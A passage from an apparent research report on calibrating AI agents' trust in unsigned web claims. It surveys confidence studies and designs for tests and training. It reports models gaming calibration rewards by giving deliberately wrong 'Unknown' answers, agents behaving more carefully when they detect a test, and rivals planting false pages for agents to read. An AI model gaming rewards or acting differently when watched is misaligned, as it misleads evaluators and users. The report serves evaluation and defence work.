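Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, where the probability a model assigns to each letter can serve as its confidence. According to Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, this was one of several studies in which larger base models had better calibration. (A base model has learned only to predict text and has had no further training as an assistant.)

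Nakkiran and colleagues extended the idea to open questions. They asked a model the same question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers were some version of "Paris", the confidence was 0.7. In more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models, including some very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The researchers think ordinary training produces this calibration. If a model had 0.7 confidence in answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its training error by lowering that confidence, provided it could predict its own answer in advance.

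The later training that turns a base model into an assistant often broke this calibration, usually by making models overconfident. Among three related versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between responses. Step-by-step reasoning could also break calibration. When base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but so many attempts went wrong that the models looked underconfident.

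People who use an assistant usually see its stated confidence rather than 50 answers to one question, and that confidence can be far too high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% on 123 answers and got 83% of them right. When the evidence was buried, it gave at least 90% confidence to 118 answers, and 81% of those were right. It gave lower confidence to only five answers, four of which were wrong. Low confidence was therefore a useful warning, but 22 other wrong answers came with confidence of at least 90%.

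*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares more models. The last column below shows the Brier score each model would have got if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with one constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
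| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a model has no access to its accuracy in advance. But it shows that Opus 4.6's stated confidence was informative about individual answers, while a reader would have done better to ignore Flash-Lite's stated confidence and assume each answer had about an even chance of being right. A human tester had the lowest calibration error in the benchmark.

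Developers who want calibration figures for a new model will probably have to measure calibration themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

### Stated confidence and what the model does

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer rather than an estimate of whether the answer is true. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence, then asked them separately whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence was only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. Confidence taken from the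 models' internal probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was usually much better at predicting whether a model would stand by its answer. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

If this carries over to claims that an agent reads, a stated confidence of 0.9 in the warehouse fire may mainly mean that the agent is ready to include the fire in its report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that was almost unrelated to the model's stated confidence, so better information may be available inside the model.

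Even a useful credence may not affect the agent's decisions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty of *λ* points for a wrong one. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is the threshold formula for acting on a claim with the loss from a missed truth set to 1. At a penalty of 9 the threshold is 0.9, and at 100 it is about 0.99. Raising the penalty almost never made the models decline more often, even when the researchers told them to use their confidence to decide.

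The researchers then had a simple program apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a very hard set of exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' results. GPT-5 mini's normalized score rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But the confidence the program relied on was still too high, so every model stayed below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

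### Confidence after a search

An agent that finds the warehouse page has just searched the web, and searching can make it more confident in wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model (3 billion parameters) on factual questions with and without a search tool, and measured its confidence on only the questions it got wrong every time. On one set of questions, average confidence in the wrong answers was 0.88 without search, 0.90 with search, and 0.95 after further training in how to search, even though accuracy on the whole set rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, probably because a program that fails gives clear feedback. Larger models may behave differently.

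Calibration also depends on what the search finds. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration got worse when none of the ten passages given to a model helped with the question, and became very good when one of them did. If agents behave similarly, their confidence is least reliable after a failed search, when an unsigned page may be all they have. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search helped with economics and sport but was often useless or harmful for politics and for science and technology.

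A consistent answer also doesn't show that a model will resist a misleading page. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. But the added text never corrected a real mistake, so a model that ignored all of it would have got a perfect score.

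### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a related figure for the newest models. Its benchmark has 3,000 factual questions, and according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models answer them without tools. The firm's "hallucination rate", defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

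One measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

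The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, and it got about 5% of all the questions wrong. Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

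The rate leaves out stated confidence, so it can't show whether a model warned the user that it was guessing. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Since the models have nothing to read, the rate also doesn't measure trust in other people's claims. A model that admits it doesn't remember a fact might still believe the first unsigned page that offers an answer.

### A test for unsigned claims

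To measure trust in untraceable claims directly, a developer could vary a claim's source and truth separately while keeping the rest of the wording fixed. The developer would write a false counterpart to each true claim by changing one detail, such as which supplier's warehouse burned. Each claim, true or false, would appear on three versions of the same page.

| Version | What the page shows | What the agent can find by checking |
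|---|---|---|
| Named | The publisher that carried the report | The report in that publisher's archive |
| Unnamed | No byline, publisher or source line | No record of where the report came from |
| Falsely named | A publisher that never carried the report | An archive without the report |

With true and false claims, this makes six combinations. A false claim on a correctly named page represents an honest publisher's mistake. The developer needs a sealed copy of part of the web to control the archives and to avoid publishing reports of invented fires.

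An agent without a search tool can't tell the named pages from the falsely named ones, so it should treat them alike. If the agent has a search tool, any difference in how it treats them shows whether it checks names or just reads them. The sealed web should also contain independent evidence about some of the claims, such as a fire service's log. Otherwise even a perfect agent could do no better than give the twins the same credence.

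The developer should report at least four results:

- the share of false claims the agent accepts
- the share of true claims it rejects
- the change in its credence when only the label changes
- the cost of the actions it takes

If a test reports only how often an agent accepts false claims, an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score, as it does on the SMeL Test's single-document task. Accepting a claim could mean stating it as fact, and rejecting it could mean denying it or leaving it out. The developer also has to report how often the agent passes a claim on with a warning about its source, because an agent that attached the same warning to everything would otherwise appear to make no errors.

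The developer should measure the change in credence in odds. If the agent gives a claim 0.6 on the unnamed page and 0.8 on the named one, its odds rise from 1.5 to 4, a factor of about 2.7. This factor should match how much more reliable named reports are. If 90% of the named reports in a test are true and 70% of the unnamed ones are, a name should multiply the odds by about 3.9, so this agent would be giving names too little weight. Artificial Analysis already uses the approach of changing only the presentation in AA-Symmetry, which tests whether a model's decision holds when someone moves or rewords the options.

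Evaluators should measure the harm from an agent's errors in a separate conversation where it acts instead of stating a credence, because models can recognize good evidence without using it. The agent could decide whether to reserve stock, where a missed fire is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and whether to cancel a contract, where the reverse is true. An agent that always acts would do well on the first task and very badly on the second. Applying the threshold formula to the agent's stated credences would then show how much of the harm comes from poor credences and how much from failing to follow them.

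About 400 claims in each combination would give a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points for the difference between two acceptance rates. Comparing the same claim under different labels should narrow that margin. The developer should also repeat the test on several days, since Bronder's results for Claude Opus 5 changed noticeably within four days.

Matched twins show how a label affects the agent's trust, but not how well the agent judges real pages, where a writer's carelessness may be visible in the text. To measure that, the developer needs a second set, made up of real unsigned claims that have since been confirmed or refuted.

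### How many of the claims should be true

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of true claims in a test, as Kumaran notes, but the Brier score and ECE do. Suppose the developer gives the sorting agent from the earlier example a new set in which only 30 of 100 claims are true. If it sorts true and false claims as well as before, it gives 0.9 to about 23 true claims and 14 false ones, so only 62% of the claims it rates 0.9 are true. Its AUROC stays the same, but its Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.23, which is worse than if it had given every claim 0.3.

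The share of true claims in a test should match the share the agent will meet in its work. A developer can estimate that share by checking a random sample of the unsigned pages that the agent's searches return. The sample has to include dull claims as well as the ones fact-checkers investigate, because fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful. Using equal numbers of true and false claims is convenient, but an agent that had correctly learned that most unsigned notices on port sites are true would then look gullible, and an agent too suspicious for ordinary use would look better than it is.

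Nobody will know exactly what share of claims are true, and that share could change if people plant more false ones. The developer can test all six combinations equally, then weight the results to show how the agent would score if 30%, 50% or 70% of claims were true. The weights can also reflect a case where named pages are more reliable than unnamed ones.

Weighting changes the score but not the share of true claims the agent assumed when it answered. So in one run, the developer should tell the agent how many claims of each type are true. If its calibration becomes good, the agent could already judge the evidence and had only assumed the wrong share. If its calibration stays poor, the problem has another cause.

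### When the agent can tell it is a test

An agent that recognizes a test may be more careful than it would be on a real task. Invented company names, a row of nearly identical pages, or a request to rate each claim from 0 to 100 could all reveal the test. A model that suspects nothing may still be more careful when someone asks it to review a claim, as most models in Pradhan and Goley's study were when the claims were impossible statistics.

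The developer should therefore put each claim inside an ordinary job, such as vetting a supplier, with no more than one planted page per job and no mention of credibility in the instructions. The developer can then estimate the agent's credence without asking for it by varying the cost of acting and seeing when the agent acts. If the agent reserves stock when a credence of 0.1 would justify it, but not when 0.3 is needed, its credence probably lies between the two. This method works only for agents that respond to costs.

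Running the same claims as an open quiz would show how much the setting matters. If the agent did much better on the quiz than on the job, quiz scores would overstate how careful it is in use. The developer can also search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and report those cases separately, but an agent might suspect a test without writing it down.

A developer with permission to read an agent's logs from real work could also sample the unsigned claims it used or ignored, wait until the truth is known, and score them in the same way. The developer can't swap the labels on pages the agent has already read, so this check can't measure how a missing name affected the agent's credence, but it also avoids the risk that the agent will notice planted pages.

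## How to train calibrated trust

Suppose these tests show that an agent discounts every unsigned page by the same amount. A fixed penalty may be right on average, but it treats an honest port worker's post and a rival's fabrication alike. A developer who wants case-by-case judgement can intervene during initial training on ordinary text, during later training on chosen examples, during training with rewards, or in the agent's prompt.

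### Learning which sources prove right

A model's basic training rewards it only for predicting text accurately. If one source's statements help the model predict other text and another's don't, it might learn to take the first source more seriously without being told to. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this idea on invented data.

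Researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings such as "xyz", then trained a model on questions and answers about these people, which showed, for example, that xyz was a queen. The training data also included statements identifying the people, such as that xyz was Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random tags, each representing a different source. Statements with the first tag were always consistent with the answers, and statements with the second never were.

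The model then read statements about new people, with the same tags but no questions. It later answered questions about those people better if their statements had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

The model ignored a tag that was right only half the time, but it followed a tag that was right 95% of the time, even where the statement contradicted the answers the model had read. So a model may accept the rare errors of a source that is nearly always right.

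The closest thing to an unattributed claim in this study was a statement with a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly who a string stood for, the model did better on statements with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages of training. Having a new tag also differs from having no tag. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models are cautious about unknown sources by default.

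This kind of training attaches trust to labels. Pages without a label would form one large group, and the model would probably learn how reliable that group is on average, which amounts to a fixed penalty. The experiments used only toy data, so they don't show how strong the effect is when training a real model.

### Web addresses in pretraining

Developers can attach source labels to real text too. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. Their model did as well on ten standard tasks as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

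The experiments measured training efficiency, not trust, but some variations bear on missing sources. Replacing every domain with a random string worked just as well, so the model benefited from learning which pages belonged together, even without recognizable site names. Keeping only the most common domains and marking all the others "unknown" worked less well. That label groups careful port notices with hoaxes, so a developer should keep a page's address even when its author is unknown.

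Training a model only on text with source labels can also make it worse at handling text without them. One model trained with a domain on every page averaged 50.3 on the tasks when the test questions had no domain, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. When the final stage of training used unlabelled text, the average rose to 56.7.

The labels also affected the trained model's answers. It got 60.9% of commonsense questions right when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. Made-up addresses could also improve accuracy. If labels have a similar effect on how much a model trusts a page, an impostor could gain trust by using a more reputable address.

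Other kinds of label have given mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels sped up training. If the same is true of trust labels, marking pages simply as good or bad may teach a model very little.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to look for drawbacks of training with labels. Models trained this way were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but caught up with longer prompts. A one-sentence unsigned claim is a short text with no label, so a model that learned to rely on labels might judge it especially badly.

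### Fine-tuning on credibility labels

A more direct method is to show a model documents marked for credibility, along with examples of how to use the marks. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) built about 15,000 such examples in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, with documents or sentences marked as high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers and had it write explanations that referred to the marks. Other models then learned to imitate those explanations.

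The training helped a great deal. In one test, models answered questions about recent news from a mix of real and fake articles. Mistral 7B scored 0.315 when it saw the marks without training and 0.613 after training. But the researchers had given high marks to articles from reputable news sites and low marks to the fakes, so a model could do well just by following the marks.

The marks in the training examples also measured how closely a document matched the question, so the models learned to defer to a mark rather than work out whether a source was reliable. In the tests, a document's overall mark was the lower of its mark for relevance and age and its mark for the source. If a developer marked unknown sources low, the warehouse page would be marked low however specific and recent it was. The training would have taught the model to apply a fixed penalty set by the developer. The three levels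 also have no equivalent of the F that intelligence analysts give to a source nobody can judge.

Marks could support case-by-case judgement if a system could estimate them well for each page. *CrEst* (2025) tries to estimate them through weak supervision, which means learning from easily obtained but imperfect signals instead of careful human labels. This shifts the hard part of the problem from the model that answers to the system that assigns the marks.

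### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning for a narrower purpose, to stop models from changing their answers when one of two conflicting tables was repeated. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B and left one, the "teacher", unchanged. The teacher was given each table once. The other copy, the "student", was given the same tables with one repeated, and was trained to match the teacher's answer probabilities. A smaller part of the training signal, weighted 0.2 against 0.8, kept the student close to the teacher when nothing was repeated.

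They trained on tables attributed to newspapers and private people, then tested on other tables attributed to government agencies, social media users or no source. They also added a prompt telling the model to consider the sources' credibility. The average results over seven training runs, in percentage points, were:

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
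|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The improvement carried over to kinds of source that the student hadn't seen in training, so it had learned more than a rule about newspapers. But the researchers tested the method on only one small model choosing between two answers.

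The student is also trained to match the teacher's answers, so if the teacher discounts unsigned tables too much, the student will too. And because the second table in training was always a copy, the student could not learn when agreement is real confirmation. A developer could add pairs of independent reports and reward the model for becoming more confident when they agree.

### Rewarding honest confidence

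In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training strengthens the ones that earn a higher reward. Developers often give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing with complete confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

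Here *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct. It earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² if correct and −*q*² if wrong, so its expected reward is:

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its average score is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

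For example, suppose the evidence gives the warehouse fire a probability of 0.26, and the agent has to answer whether it happened.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fire | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| No fire | 1 | 0.48 |
| No fire | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Fire | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Fire | 1 | −0.48 |

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that came with several paragraphs of text. Two-thirds of the questions were missing some or all of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was almost unchanged (62.1% instead of 63.0%). Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

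On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. An agent with this fault might be 0.7 confident that the fire happened in one attempt and 0.6 confident that it didn't in the next.

This training suits unsigned claims better than credibility marks do, because the model has to notice when its evidence is inadequate. But the unhelpful paragraphs were irrelevant rather than false, so the model could learn to be less confident when the answer was missing without learning to doubt an answer that was there.

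### When a model earns more by giving up

The correctness part of the reward is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model with only the Brier penalty, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on every set of questions.

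Even when the reward includes correctness, too large a penalty can still encourage deliberately wrong answers. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, an honest answer with confidence *p* gets an average reward of 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. On the questions with missing paragraphs, this reward lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones. With rewards that allowed this strategy, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

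An agent trained this way could learn to say "Unknown" about unsigned pages in general, which might look careful. Tan and colleagues proved which rewards prevent this, and the single Brier penalty is one of them. They also found rewards that prevent it but tend to make models somewhat more or less confident. A developer worried about planted claims might prefer a reward that lowers confidence, but it would lower confidence in true claims too.

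### Confidence that stays on a few values

A model may never learn to state the true probability, even when the reward favours it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that, before this kind of training, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model tries, so a model that almost never states 0.3 gets almost no chance to learn when 0.3 is right.

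When the researchers used Damani and colleagues' reward on Qwen3 8B, calibration error fell during training, but the model got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence mostly moved between a few common values. Accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The final tests were less discouraging. The trained model's AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model, though on other subjects it rose only from 0.66 to 0.69.

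For unsigned claims, a few favourite values could easily become one, which would amount to a fixed penalty.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to teach the model a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model trains on equal numbers of answers for each target, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only from right answers.

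With Damani and colleagues' reward, this first step reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. On other subjects, AUROC improved much less than calibration error did, which suggests that a model learns a sensible level of confidence more easily than it learns to judge unfamiliar cases.

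Other methods change how the model expresses its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also scores the confidence the model states while reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from a trainable output instead of a number in the model's text. All these methods score the model's confidence in its own answers. To apply them to unattributed claims, a developer would have to ask the model whether each claim is true and know the correct answer during training.

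### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Some models recognize the better source but don't act on it, so a developer may be able to improve their judgement without training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding text to the prompts in their 500 scenarios. One version added irrelevant text of similar length, to check whether any extra text would help. Another restated the relevant facts about the sources and their reports. A third set out the same facts as a structured record, and a fourth combined that record with a general rule for weighing evidence.

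They measured how far the models' choices moved, in percentage points, when two disagreeing observers swapped track records.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Structured record | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made both models more sensitive to the observers' reliability, and the rule made them much more so. Arranging the facts in a record had no clear effect of its own on this measure, but it made the models 9.4 and 10.6 points more sensitive to whether two reports came from separate observations.

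The smaller Qwen3.5 9B hardly reacted to the track records under any prompt, with effects of 0.2 to 0.6 points. The additions did affect its answers, since the rule increased its sensitivity to separate observations from 36.2 to 58.2 points. The added text also made it more sensitive to the order of the reports, while making the larger models less sensitive. A developer therefore can't assume a prompt that works on one model will work on a smaller one.

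These prompts leave more room for case-by-case judgement than a general instruction to be sceptical, which made models in Pradhan and Goley's study distrust valid statistics too. But they help a model use facts it already has, and an unsigned page may have no track record to restate. For the warehouse page, the prompt could list what the agent has confirmed on the same site, who would gain from the claim and whether other pages copied it. The effect lasts only while the text is in the prompt and, as with the original prompts, greater sensitivity isn't necessarily better judgement.

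### A training set for unsigned claims

None of these studies trained a model specifically to judge unattributed claims. A developer could do this by putting unsigned pages in a sealed copy of part of the web, giving the agent ordinary tasks there, and scoring its credences with Damani and colleagues' reward. The pages would need to differ in ways the agent could discover.

| Unsigned page | Truth | What the agent might find |
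|---|---|---|
| A copy of an accurate report that lost its byline | True | The original, in some cases |
| A post by a witness who is hiding | True | Details that an outsider would struggle to guess |
| A careless or outdated notice | False | A later correction, in some cases |
| A claim planted by a rival | False | A motive, or signs that several sites share an owner |
| A claim the agent can test | True or false, equally often | A calculation or public record that settles it |

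Suppose half the unsigned claims are true. An agent that gives them all a credence of 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.25. If it can settle 40% of the claims by checking and has no idea about the rest, it earns 0.55. If it can also judge the rest correctly 80% of the time, and knows that it can, it earns about 0.78. The agent therefore earns more by judging case by case, but only if the pages contain clues. If all it can see is that a name is missing, it can do no better than apply a fixed penalty, and more training won't change that.

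The developer should also subtract a penalty from the reward for each check, or the agent will learn to check everything. With a penalty of 0.3, a conclusive check is worthwhile at a credence of 0.5, where it adds 0.75 to the expected reward before the penalty. At a credence of 0.9 it adds only 0.19, so the agent should answer without checking.

The easiest shortcut for a model to learn is that signed claims are true and unsigned ones false. The developer can prevent this by including false signed claims and true unsigned ones in the training data. But a signature should still help predict whether a claim is true, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model ignored a tag that was right only half the time. If signed claims are more reliable than unsigned ones in the agent's real work, they should be more reliable in training by about the same amount.

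A model might also learn to recognize who wrote the fakes. In Pan and colleagues' news test, language models wrote all the fake articles and the real ones came from news sites, so style alone could have identified the fakes. Having the same mix of people and models write both true and false pages would remove that clue. Subject matter can also reveal which claims were planted. If every planted claim is bad news about a company, the agent may learn to dismiss bad news, so some planted claims should be companies' praise of themselves.

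The agent can also learn a shortcut from search results. If every true claim has a confirming record somewhere in the sealed web, the agent will learn that finding nothing means a claim is false. Some true claims should therefore appear nowhere else, and some false ones should have planted confirmations. Similarly, if repeated claims are always copies, the agent may learn to ignore agreement, so the set needs some independent reports that agree.

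A model can learn the overall share of true claims in its training set, even a varied one, and apply that share everywhere. To prevent this, the developer can make the share differ between sites and let the agent estimate it from other claims on the same site. Some tasks should score the agent's actions as well as the credence it states.

Finally, the developer should keep some kinds of site and some tactics for planting false claims out of training and test the agent on them. If the agent separates true from false claims well on familiar sites but gives nearly every claim on a new kind of site the same credence, it is applying a fixed penalty there.
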